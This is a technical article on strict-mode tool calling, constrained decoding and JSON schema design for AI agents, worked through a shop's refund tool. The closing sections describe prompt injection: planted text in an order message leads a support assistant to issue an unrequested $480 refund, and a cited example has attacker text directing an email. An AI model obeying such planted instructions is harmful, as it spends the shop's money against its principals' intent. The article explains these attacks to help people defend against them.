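- Claude may miscapitalize an `enum` or `const` value, and the API reports no error.
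- If a fine-tuned OpenAI model makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI turns strict mode off for those calls.

Truncation is the most dangerous of these for the refund tool. Anthropic writes required keys first and optional ones afterwards, so a call cut off near the end might look like this:

```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-104233", "amount_cents": 2500, "reason": "damaged"
```

An ordinary JSON parser rejects this because the closing brace is missing. But some harnesses repair broken JSON, and adding the brace produces a call that passes the full schema. If the model had been about to write `item_return`, the shop would read the repaired call as meaning that the customer keeps the item. A validator can't detect this omission, so the harness has to check why the model stopped before repairing the JSON.

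A validator is still needed for most of the other cases. It catches a miscapitalized reason, a malformed call from a model whose strict mode was off, and any amount outside the limits that Anthropic's strict mode can't enforce.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid call. It does not account for how likely the model is to complete a valid call after each remaining token, and this changes which valid calls the model writes.

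One step earlier in the four-key `issue_refund` example, the model has just finished `reason`, and the only key left is the optional `note`. Suppose it would write a comma next 90% of the time and a closing brace 10% of the time. After a comma, it would write `note` 10% of the time and an undeclared key such as `dry_run` the other 90%. The comma therefore leads to a valid call only 10% of the time, while the brace always does.

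The mask has to allow the comma, because `note` could follow it. So the model still writes a comma 90% of the time, and the mask then allows only `note`. As a result, 90% of calls include a note, compared with 9% without the mask.

The alternative is to remove only the invalid calls and keep the model's relative probabilities for the valid ones. The comma followed by a valid ending has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the brace has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Valid calls therefore have a total probability of 0.19, and the comma's share is 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%.

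| Finished call | No constraint | Masking | Valid calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| With a note | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| With an undeclared key | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this distortion and proposed a way to correct it. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish validly. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives it from Bayes' rule. If h is that chance, the corrected probability is

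p(v) × h(after v) / h(now).

For the comma, this is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19, or 47% again. h is hard to compute because that would mean considering everything the model might write next.

A simple way to avoid the problem is for the harness to let the model write freely, discard any invalid call and start again from the same prompt. This method, called rejection sampling, produces exactly the proportions in the last column. But only 19% of attempts succeed in this example, so each valid call takes more than five attempts on average. Sending the model an error message before it tries again is usually more efficient, but it changes the prompt and therefore the proportions.

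Park and colleagues' method learns from earlier samples which openings tend to fail, but Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, found that it ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. They instead trained a small model to estimate h from the position in the grammar and the candidate token, using 1,000 free completions for each grammar. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, their versions that used both inputs came about four to five times closer to the correct proportions than masking, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. The tests used database queries and a small formal language, not tool calls.

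A proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It shows that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. The proof assumes that the schema accepts the correct answer and that invalid answers count as wrong. It follows from the formula for q. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, which is never more than 1, so the probability of any complete valid answer can't fall.

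The table is consistent with the proof, since masking makes neither kind of valid call less likely. But if the correct call is the one without a note, masking leaves its probability at 10%, while discarding invalid calls and retrying raises it to 53%. Masking is therefore no worse than a single unconstrained attempt, but it can be much worse than a harness that retries.

The numbers in this example are extreme. If the model would have followed the schema 99% of the time without enforcement, all three columns would be nearly the same for valid calls. The distortion matters for weak models, confusing schemas and perhaps long sessions like the one in which Opus kept inventing keys.

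### The 2024 argument about answer quality

The dispute over quality began with a wider claim that models reason less well when they have to answer in a required format. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON, and concluded that format restrictions can hurt reasoning, although they help with classification. In one task, which was to join the last letters of four names, Llama-3-8B scored around 70% in ordinary text and under 10% in JSON.

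In November of that year, .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that one of the recorded JSON prompts for the task included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not name a tool, describe the fields or mention JSON. The ordinary-text prompt specified the format of the answer. The original study had also used a second language model to extract answers from the text.

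Kurt rewrote the prompts and ran the same model on three tasks:

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The company .txt has a commercial interest in this result, and the differences are small. But the criticism of the prompt is easy to check, and it is hard to rebut because a model that hasn't been told what to write will do badly whether or not software restricts its tokens.

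Two 2025 papers addressed narrower questions. JSONSchemaBench tested how well constrained decoding produces valid output, not whether that output is correct. The paper on CRANE, a method that lets a model reason before it answers within a grammar, proved that if the grammar allows only a finite set of answers and nothing before them, the model can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Letting the model reason first removes this limit.

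### The prompt, the mask and the room to reason

Strict output can therefore affect quality in several ways. Asking for a format in the prompt may change how the model approaches the task, the mask restricts which tokens it can choose, and the schema may leave it no room to reason before answering. Later experiments tried to measure these effects separately.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They compared free-form answers with answers to prompts that asked for a format such as JSON or XML, both with and without a mask. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points.

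Verma ran a similar comparison on 200 GSM8K problems and got a very different result for one model:

| Models | Change from asking for the format | Further change from masking |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open-weight models | −3.9 points | −1.6 points |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4 | −25.3 |

The drop for Llama is too large to dismiss as noise, since Verma repeated the test with five random seeds. Distortion may partly explain it, and so may a grammar that made it hard for this model to work through the problem before answering. The scores alone can't determine the cause, but they do show that an average over several models can hide one that masking hurts badly.

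These measurements are also easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B solved only 27% of the problems in free form, although it normally solves about 92%. He had left its thinking mode on, and most answers hit the length limit before reaching a result. The error produced an apparent format effect of 27 points.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format identical and found that masking helped. They tested ten open models, often with schemas tighter than a field that accepts any text. For the last-letters task, the schema accepted only four-letter answers. That restriction raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4% when Qwen3-8B reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer as plain text. Rules about the answer itself helped more consistently than rules about the JSON around it, with gains of up to 17.4%. The `pattern` on `order_id` could likewise improve the model's calls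 as well as check them, if the customer has given a complete order number.

Letting the model reason before it answers makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues turned on thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer, for both structured and free-form answers. Averaged over the formats, no model scored more than about three points lower with structured answers on any of the three tests. Writing a free-form answer first and converting it afterwards also worked, but required a second request. In January, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed combining free-form reasoning and structured output in a single response, by letting the model reason freely until it writes a particular token that switches masking on.

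Strict mode on a reasoning model works in much the same way, because Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to Claude's thinking. This has made some older advice outdated. In 2024, OpenAI suggested putting a field for reasoning steps before the answer in the schema. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. For the explanation to come before the answer, it also has to be a required field, because Anthropic puts optional fields last.

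Newer commercial models mostly lose little accuracy when they write JSON. Lee and colleagues found no average loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast, even with thinking off. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that a format reduces accuracy when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with and without JSON, but Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition math. A Haiku model scored 80.7% with a detailed prompt in prose and 52.5% with an equally informative one that asked for JSON. Choosing one of four refund reasons is far from the limit of any current commercial model, but working out a partial refund across several discounts might be close to the limit of a small one.

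### What happens with tool calls

Most of these experiments used math and logic problems, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. In a tool call, a constraint can determine which actions are available as well as how the model writes them.

Verma tested tool calls directly, using two categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. He counted a call as correct if it named the expected function and had the expected arguments.

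| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, masked | Correct call, free | Correct call, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Masking fixed Qwen's formatting and changed nothing for the other two models, which already produced valid formatting. Llama's accuracy didn't fall here, although it had lost 25 points on math. This may be because tool arguments are short and mostly copied from the request, so a mask has less to disturb. Even with perfect formatting, more than 40% of calls were wrong.

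Verma also tried a reasoning model, but the scoring program couldn't read its calls and marked most of them invalid. So there is little direct evidence on how masking affects tool calls by today's leading reasoning models. The results with thinking turned on suggest the effect is small.

A constraint does more damage when it covers the decision whether to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models ten tool names and the option of answering "None," in English and Korean. "None" was correct in half the cases. Lee used the same prompt in three conditions: unrestricted output, unrestricted output that stopped after one line, and one line limited to the eleven permitted answers.

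Compared with free writing, the restricted condition clearly lowered accuracy on the "None" cases in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly raised it in none. When a tool was needed, it did better than free writing in all six. Lee's middle condition shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered accuracy by 20 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so the net change was only half a point.

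He also measured how much probability the model had placed on forbidden tokens before masking. This figure strongly predicted the loss on individual questions when it was above about 48%, but not when it was lower. This fits the refund example, in which masking caused trouble because most of the model's probability was on calls the schema forbids.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Restricting a 7-billion-parameter model to valid tool names raised its accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, which tests whether a model recognizes when no tool fits, a smaller model's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

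Strict mode usually avoids this problem because it starts later. In the open-source engine mistral.rs, for instance, it constrains the arguments only after the model has decided to call a tool, according to mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling*. Developers can still cause the problem with a separate setting that forces a call. If the shop forced `issue_refund` on every message, the model would produce a valid refund call even when a customer had only asked about delivery times.

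A mask can also prevent tool calls altogether. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a production agent that stopped using its tools after its developers added a JSON Schema for the final reply. The serving software applied the schema's grammar from the first token, so the mask blocked the text that begins a tool call, which isn't part of such a reply. The model then wrote a valid reply without looking anything up. At the shop, a reply schema with a `status` field could lead the assistant to write `"refunded"` when it had never called `issue_refund`.

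Li and colleagues fixed this by running the tools first, without the reply schema, and then formatting the answer in a second pass. Anthropic's API allows strict tools and a reply schema in the same request. Developers who run an open model on their own servers should test the combination, because the replies will pass every format check even if the tools have stopped working.

The shop can measure how strict mode affects its own model by running the same customer messages with the setting on and off, including some messages that don't call for a refund. For each message, it should record whether the model called the right tool, or correctly called none, and whether the order number, amount and reason were right. If it counts only valid calls, strict mode will always look better.

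## Which legitimate calls does a closed schema break?

When a validator rejects a legitimate call, it at least produces an error. In strict mode, the model instead writes another call that the schema permits, and the tool runs.

### Search filters that arrive empty

*Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a tool that queries a product database. The tool takes an `entity`, a `field` to look up and a set of `filters`. When a user asks, "Show me all colors for NorthPeak products," the model should set `filters` to `{"brand": "NorthPeak"}`. In strict mode, GPT-5.1 sent an empty object or null instead. Without the brand, the query would look up the colors of every product in the catalog. Three shorter requests, for a brand, a category and both together, also produced `{}`.

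The developer had declared `filters` in Python as a dictionary that could hold any keys. OpenAI's toolkit turned that into the following schema:

```json
"filters": {
  "anyOf": [
    { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false },
    { "type": "null" }
  ]
}
```

The schema declares no keys for the object and rejects undeclared ones, so the only valid object is `{}`. The post's title attributes the problem to the model ignoring context, and the developer tried putting examples in the descriptions and rules in the prompt. Neither could have worked, because the mask blocks the key `brand` whatever the prompt contains. Better training, also requested in the post, wouldn't help either. In the documentation for the model server vLLM, *Tool Calling* describes this kind of guarantee as covering "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one."

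An empty object can have other causes. On the forum of a WordPress page builder, Jonas_Ullrich reported in *NO BUG* that a tool for creating posts kept receiving `{}` instead of a title and a status. He blamed a missing `"additionalProperties": true`, but someone pointed out in a reply that JSON Schema allows extra keys by default. The actual cause was a lighter model that dropped the arguments, and a stronger model sent them. The person who replied suggested comparing the schema the harness received, the arguments the model wrote and the request that reached the server to find where the keys first disappear, which works for both cases.

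The cleanest fix for the product search is to declare the filters in the schema. `brand` and `category` become ordinary keys that accept a string or null, and the model can't misspell them. But every new filter then needs a schema change, and a catalog with hundreds of attributes would run into the providers' limits on schema complexity.

The other common repair replaces the map with a list of name–value pairs:

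```json
"filters": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string" },
      "value": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["name", "value"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model can now write `[{"name": "brand", "value": "NorthPeak"}]`, and strict mode accepts the schema because every object in it is closed. But the names of the filters have become values, and the schema checks them only as text:

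- A misspelled name such as `brnad` passes.
- The list can contain `brand` twice with different values, and the code has to decide whether that means "either" or is a mistake.
- All values share one type, so a price limit arrives as the string `"50"`.
- The schema has no simple way to insist that a particular filter is present.

An `enum` on `name` fixes the spelling problem but not the other three. If the names stay free, the list accepts any name, just as an open schema does. Suppose the refund tool had such a list for extra bookkeeping details, and the code copied each pair into the refund record. The pair `approval_status` and `approved` would pass, and the shop would again pay out the $480 refund that no manager had seen. A list of HTTP headers has the same weakness, since the model could write an `Authorization` header. Code that reads a list with free names therefore needs its own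 allow-list of names.

A developer can also leave strict mode off for this one tool and keep the map. `"additionalProperties": { "type": "string" }` permits any key with a text value, and an ordinary validator enforces that. The developer who filed the bug report tried to turn strict mode off, got an error from the Python toolkit and asked OpenAI to allow it. OpenAI's current guide gives `strict: false` as the way to opt out. The harness then has to handle malformed calls again, which is a minor drawback for a product search.

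### When null means "not given" and when it means "delete"

Composio's *Simplified Schemas for Optional Fields* (2026) distinguishes optional keys, which can be absent, from nullable keys, which can hold null. OpenAI's strict mode allows nullable keys but not optional ones, so null must mean "not given," and other software may already use null to mean something else.

Imagine that the shop adds an `update_customer` tool with the keys `email`, `phone` and `address`. Dana asks to change her email address, and in strict mode the model writes all three keys:

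```json
{ "email": "dana@new.example", "phone": null, "address": null }
```

The model has correctly used null to record that Dana gave no new phone number or address. But the shop's customer database might accept changes as JSON Merge Patch, and under *RFC 7396*, which defines that format, a null in a patch removes the existing value. If the tool forwards the arguments unchanged, the call is valid and the update succeeds, but it deletes Dana's phone number and address, leaving the shop without an address for the next delivery.

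Deleting nulls before the update protects the address, but then Dana can't have her phone number removed when she asks. The shop can give deletion its own key, say `clear_fields`, a list that may contain `phone` and `address`. Null then always means "not given." This requires one more key and a check for conflicts, because the model could write a new phone number and list `phone` under `clear_fields` in the same call.

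Null can also make a harmless call fail. Providers return null for fields the model chose not to fill, but validation in Mastra, a framework for building agents, expects those fields to be absent, as Abuhaithem (2026) explains in a proposed fix, *fix(schema-compat): apply .default() / .optional() semantics when models return null*. Although the models had done what strict mode required, fields with a default value failed with every provider, and optional fields failed with every provider except OpenAI.

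The rule that every key must be required also applies to nested objects, but tools that convert schemas don't always apply it there. On LangChain's forum, meharaz733 posted a tool for recording customers' orders, in which each item had a name, a quantity and an optional price and note. OpenAI rejected the whole tool because `price` was missing from the item's `required` list. According to a reply, LangChain makes every key required at the top level but leaves nested objects unchanged. The fix was to delete the default values for the price and note, which made both keys required but nullable.

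Skyfire's *Agent Tool Calling Chaos* describes several of these problems in one payment tool. Skyfire runs a payment service for AI agents, and the tool creates a token that takes money from the buyer's wallet. It originally required three arguments: an amount, a seller and a fixed-format tag that buyers could use to label their own transactions.

1. Agents built with the framework AutoGen couldn't write the tag's format reliably, so Skyfire made the tag optional.
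2. An agent running GPT-4o with OpenAI's structured outputs then failed, because that feature doesn't allow optional keys. Skyfire made the tag required but nullable.
3. Skyfire added two more nullable arguments, an expiry time and a list of permissions. Agents using Anthropic's models sent the string `"null"` instead of the value null. This broke both new arguments at once, since one needed a number and the other an array. AutoGen couldn't handle nullable types at all.
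4. Skyfire removed all three extras. The tool now takes an amount and a seller.

The final version works with every framework Skyfire tried, but buyers have lost the tag, the expiry time and the permissions. Skyfire's account dates from the time of GPT-4o, so its list of which models fail at what is probably out of date. One hazard doesn't depend on the model. The string `"null"` causes a visible error where a number or an array is expected, but it is valid where a string is expected. In `issue_refund`, a `note` of `"null"` would pass every check and go into the shop's records.

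Making every field required also removes the distinction between a null field and a missing one. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes fields that have a value, are explicitly null, or are missing. It counts a missing field as an omission if the document contained the information, and a value where there should be null as a hallucination. In OpenAI's strict mode, the model can't leave out a key, so a null under `item_return` may mean that the customer is keeping the item or that the model overlooked the return. The explicit choice `keep`, which suited the camera shop, solves this too.

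Some schemas require a field and don't allow it to be null. A user of the automation tool n8n wanted an agent to add a person to a sales database with only a name. *Allow MCP tools to treat $fromAI() parameters as optional* reports that the call failed unless it also included an organization number, emails and phone numbers. The sample call that passes uses `"abc"` for every email and phone number. A model that knows only the name has to fill in similar placeholders.

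### Choices the designer left out

An `enum` can force a model to invent a value even when the model follows the schema perfectly. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this with support tickets. Each ticket had realistic details, such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's message it had only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The schema asked for the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, an array of complaints and a representative quote.

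GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for all 20 tickets. For instance, it reported that a customer was "frustrated," apparently because the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three tickets but never invented a quote, because it could write in a text field that none was available. The same model made nothing up when it answered in ordinary prose or when the schema offered `insufficient_evidence` as a value.

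So adding an escape value works, for that model. Usman also ran a larger test on thirteen models, in which they had to describe the public's reaction to a post whose replies weren't shown:

| Model | Invents a reaction in prose | With an escape value | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

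Without an escape value, Opus did well mostly by breaking the schema, which it did in 39 of 53 trials. It could do this because the schemas were only in the prompt, with no mask to enforce them. Usman then repeated the test under constrained decoding with five open-weight models. In about 200 trials, these models never used the escape value on the three fields that mattered, although the mask allowed it. Teams running a small open model can't assume that adding `unknown` to a list of allowed values will change anything.

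The wording around the escape value affects how reliably models use it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice math questions and let models either pick one of the remaining options or write ABSTAIN. Only wrong picks lost points. The models still picked a wrong option between 10% and 52% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 21%. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had consistently solved before, it picked a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was right. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. A math quiz is quite different from a refund form, but the finding is easy to apply, since the description of `reason` can state when to use `other`.

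Minimum array lengths put similar pressure on a model. *Padding to k* (2026) asked models to list all the requests in a text, with a schema that set a minimum of one, three or five. Six of eight open-weight models lengthened their lists to meet the minimum, as did the hosted models in all nine runs. Some systems explicitly tell models to use filler. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models extract data from images, tells them to use the first value of an `enum` when they can't find a required value and the schema gives no default. The first refund reason in `issue_refund` is `damaged`, so under that rule the shop's reports would record a damaged mug for every customer who gave no reason.

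The refund schema already has `other`, but it also needs `not_stated` for a customer who gives no reason. For unforeseen reasons, dottxt's *Enum With Fallback*, a guide from the company .txt, pairs `other` with a short description that the model must write. Adapted to the refund tool, it looks like this:

```json
"reason": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "code": {
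          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received", "not_stated"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["code"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "code": { "type": "string", "const": "other" },
        "explanation": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["code", "explanation"],
      "additionalProperties": false
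    }
  ]
}
```

This gives the same result as the `if` and `then` rule that required a note with `other`, but strict mode can enforce it. Somebody has to read the explanations and add codes for the frequent ones. If the shop's policy depends on the reason, a refund marked `other` or `not_stated` has to go to a person or a default rule, whereas one marked `damaged` could have been processed directly.

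Escape values can also help when a model is bad at returning nothing. *Don't fight your LLM, redirect it* describes a programmer's attempt to have Gemini 2.5 Pro find the files in a project that define an API. He told it to return nothing for any other file, but it kept returning false matches. He then had it label every file with one of five categories, including `OTHER`, and discarded everything not labelled as an API definition, which worked immediately. This is a single anecdote, but `issue_refund` could similarly accept accurate labels for which the code then refuses a refund.

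### Keys from newer software

A strict receiver also rejects undeclared keys that come from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. Many of the documented cases involve the request that a harness sends to the model's server, which contains the tool definitions, rather than a tool call, but the mechanism is the same.

In *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, Kevin was using Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents, with a model on vLLM. Semantic Kernel's tool definitions included `strict`, a setting OpenAI had recently added. vLLM copies OpenAI's interface but didn't recognize the key, so it refused the request with "Extra inputs are not permitted." Semantic Kernel had set `strict` to `false`, so the request didn't need the feature that vLLM lacked.

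vLLM has since added support for `strict`, but loosening one program isn't always enough. A later reply in the thread *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting* explains that some Mistral models on vLLM pass their messages to a second library, which has its own ban on extra fields. A request has to satisfy the strictest program on its route.

A similar failure spread more widely in 2026. Anthropic introduced a key called `eager_input_streaming`, which makes a tool's arguments arrive sooner by sending them before the server has checked that they are valid JSON. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* notes that on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejects this key, although it supports the same feature through an older header. Users ran into the mismatch without having written the key themselves:

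- In the thread *API Error*, people using version 2.1.72 of Claude Code reported that every request failed. Some went back to older versions, and one pointed out that this meant doing without security patches.
- A developer sending requests to Bedrock through Vercel's AI Gateway reported that a request which worked on April 16 failed on April 17, with no change on his side. *AI Gateway AWS Bedrock fails with 400 error tools.0.custom.eager_input_streaming* (2026) adds that the identical request succeeded when the gateway sent it to Anthropic. He suspected that an update to the gateway had begun adding the key.

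The setting that caused this trouble affects how quickly text arrives, and the "must ignore" rule would have prevented the problem. In *openai-compatible frontend does not allow additional attributes at the request bodies*, an issue on the tracker for Nvidia's model server, Triton, ahakanbaba complains more generally that rejecting unknown fields discourages people from adopting the software, but grants that there may be good reasons for rejecting them.

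A client can add metadata to a tool call's arguments, which a closed schema then rejects. In *Question about the behavior of MCP Client Tool (HTTP Streaming)*, an n8n user had built an MCP server with a tool that opens support tickets and takes an email address, a subject and an error log. n8n sent these plus `sessionId`, `action`, `toolCallId` and `chatInput`, and the server rejected the call with four errors. Changing the prompt didn't help, because the model hadn't written the extra keys. Another user, in *Help on attaching a Remote MCP Server as 'MCP Client Tool'*, got the same sort of rejection over `toolCallId` alone.

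The first user solved it by declaring the four extra arguments in the tool. But the declared keys then appear in the schema the model reads, so the model may start filling them in itself. He later preferred a patch that, before the server validates a call, deletes any argument the function doesn't list. The patch applies to every tool on the server, so if the server also had `issue_refund`, the patch would drop `dry_run` from those calls too.

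The rejection also showed that n8n was sending the user's latest chat message, stored in `chatInput`, to whichever server hosted the tool. In the error, that message was the single word "yes." A tolerant server would have received every message, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Three ways to let old and new software talk

With **versioning**, each side states which version or features it supports and receives only what it can understand. In MCP's July 2026 revision, clients send the protocol version and their capabilities with every request instead of settling them once at the start of a session, according to the source code of tower-mcp, an independent MCP library. The Model Context Protocol's *Class MetaKeys* forbids servers to infer a client's capabilities from its earlier requests. Versioning is the safest of the three for keys that change what a request does, but it is also the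 most work, because somebody has to keep the old forms running and test the combinations.

A **reserved extension key** is one entry in the message where senders may put things the receiver hasn't declared. MCP has such a key, `_meta`, which sits beside the tool's arguments. If n8n put its session number there, the refund request might look like this, leaving out the protocol's own entries:

```json
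{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "ORD-104233",
      "amount_cents": 2500,
      "reason": "damaged"
    },
    "_meta": { "example.com/sessionId": "e7ea107d" }
  }
}
```

The tool's schema can stay closed because it applies only to `arguments`. The model never receives `_meta` and can't write to it. But the schema doesn't check `_meta` either, so the refund function mustn't take the amount, the order or an approval from it. Using `_meta` also wouldn't stop n8n from sending the customer's chat messages.

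**Ignoring unknown keys** needs no agreement in advance, and it would have fixed the failures with `eager_input_streaming` and `"strict": false`. But if Kevin's request had contained `"strict": true`, an old server that ignored the key would have run the model without enforcing the schema, while the developer believed that every call would match it. As with the stray keys in Pi's edit tool, the risk depends on the key's value, so even a list of ignorable keys isn't quite enough.

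The shop will face the same mismatch with its own tool. When it adds `item_return`, a model that has already read the new schema may call a server that still runs the old one, and a customer's correct call fails. The shop can avoid this by updating the server before it publishes the new schema. To remove a key, it publishes a schema without the key, waits for running conversations to end, and then stops accepting the key on the server. A new key should be optional at first, because a required one breaks every call from a model that has read the old schema. Automatic schema updates are convenient, but they can also widen what a tool can do, so somebody should review them.

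### Code, commands and queries

Some tools need input that no list of keys can describe. Suppose the shop's managers have an assistant that answers questions about refunds by querying the database. The simplest tool takes the query as a string. Both of these calls match its schema:

```json
{ "sql": "SELECT reason, COUNT(*) FROM refunds GROUP BY reason" }
```

```json
{ "sql": "DELETE FROM refunds" }
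```

The schema is closed, so it rejects undeclared keys such as `dry_run`, and strict mode accepts it. But the query determines what the call does, and the schema checks only that the query is text. A `pattern` that requires the query to begin with `SELECT` blocks the second call but still allows `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM refunds`.

Developers sometimes get around closed objects by having the model write product filters as a string that contains JSON. Strict mode enforces only that the value is a string, so it doesn't guarantee that the filters inside are valid. The tool has to parse the string and check the result against a second schema, and parsing can fail because of a missing brace, which the token mask would have prevented in an ordinary object.

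Wrapping text in JSON adds a small overhead because the model has to escape every line break and quotation mark. According to AWS, line breaks at the end of a string argument were also sometimes lost before Claude Sonnet 4.5. A schema wouldn't catch that, and some files need the final line break.

OpenAI offers an alternative called custom tools. The model sends the tool plain text instead of a JSON object, so a program arrives as a program. By default nothing constrains the text, which is honest about how little the JSON version was checking. The developer can also attach a grammar, written either as a regular expression or in a notation called Lark, and OpenAI then applies constrained decoding to the text. A Lark grammar for the managers' queries might be:

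```
start: "SELECT " FIELD " FROM refunds WHERE " test (" AND " test)*
test: FIELD OP NUMBER
FIELD: "amount_cents" | "days_since_order"
OP: " < " | " > " | " = "
NUMBER: /[0-9]{1,6}/
```

The first line defines a query as a field, the fixed table `refunds`, and one or more tests joined by `AND`. The model can write `SELECT amount_cents FROM refunds WHERE amount_cents > 40000 AND days_since_order < 30`, but it can't write `DELETE`, a semicolon or the name of another table. Like an allow-list of keys, the grammar also blocks harmless requests. The model can't query refunds by reason, because the grammar has no `GROUP BY` and no `reason` field.

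Grammars are harder to write than schemas. OpenAI supports only part of Lark's notation and may reject a grammar that is too complex. Free text between two fixed markers has to go into a single regular expression, because the lexer, which splits the text into pieces, takes the longest match regardless of the intended structure. OpenAI also warns that if a grammar forces the model too far from what it would normally write, the output can be valid but very long or repetitive.

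Even OpenAI's own example, a tool that saves a timestamp, has gaps. Its regular expression is meant for text such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM," but it accepts any one or two digits as the day, so February 99th passes. The tool's description specifies 24-hour time, but the expression requires AM or PM, so the mask blocks the output of a model that follows the description.

Custom tools are also specific to OpenAI. An MCP tool has to accept a JSON object, so a developer who publishes a query tool for several models must again put the query in a string field and have the server check it against the grammar.

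For shell commands, a developer can recover some structure by splitting the command into a `program`, chosen from an `enum`, and a list of `args`. The model can then run `git` or `find` but can't start another program by adding a semicolon, provided the code passes the arguments directly to the program instead of to a shell. However, the model also can't connect programs with pipes, which is much of what makes a shell useful. The arguments are still free text, so the model could still delete files through an option of `find`.

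A complete grammar for Python would accept every valid program, including one that erases the disk, so the limits on tools that run code have to come from the environment where the code runs. If the managers' assistant connects to the database through an account that can only read the refunds table, `DELETE FROM refunds` fails however the model writes it, and the query that counts refunds by reason still works.

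## What harm does a strict schema stop, and what passes through it?

The schema of `issue_refund` restricts only the form of a call, so a harmful call gets through if it has the same form as an ordinary one. A read-only database account gives stronger protection because it blocks writes however the model words the query. Each call below is a variation on the $25 refund for Dana's cracked mug, and a validator checks it against the strict schema, including the schema's limits on the amount.

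| Harmful change to the call | Schema | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| adds `"approval_status": "approved"` | rejects | code that reads its arguments by name |
| sets `order_id` to `%` | rejects | a safely built database query |
| sets `reason` to `"vip_bonus"` | rejects | the refund code |
| sets the amount to $2,500,000 | rejects | the order's remaining balance |
| gives another customer's order number | accepts | a check on who owns the order |
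| asks for $480 on a $500 order because of one mug | accepts | a record of what each item cost |
| gives `damaged` for a mug that arrived whole | accepts | a photo, or a person |
| puts an instruction to another model in `note` | accepts | keeping `note` away from other models |

A schema validator checks the form of a tool call but lacks the information needed to determine whether the call is permitted, which depends on who is asking, what they are asking for and where the values in the call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an office assistant's email tool. In some tasks, the user wants to email a colleague called Lily. In others, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker's text tells the assistant to email Lily. Her address is the same valid string in both cases, so the schema accepts it either way.

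### A valid refund that nobody requested

Suppose the shop's support staff have their own assistant, which can refund any customer's order. An employee asks it to refund Dana's mug. The assistant looks up the order and reads the messages attached to it. Someone outside the shop has planted an instruction in one of them to refund a different order, and the model follows it:

```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-104871", "amount_cents": 48000, "reason": "damaged" }
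```

This is a prompt injection, and every part of the call fits the schema. Strict mode doesn't help, because it only ensures that the attacker's refund is well formed. The order-ownership check can't stop it either, because staff are allowed to refund anyone.

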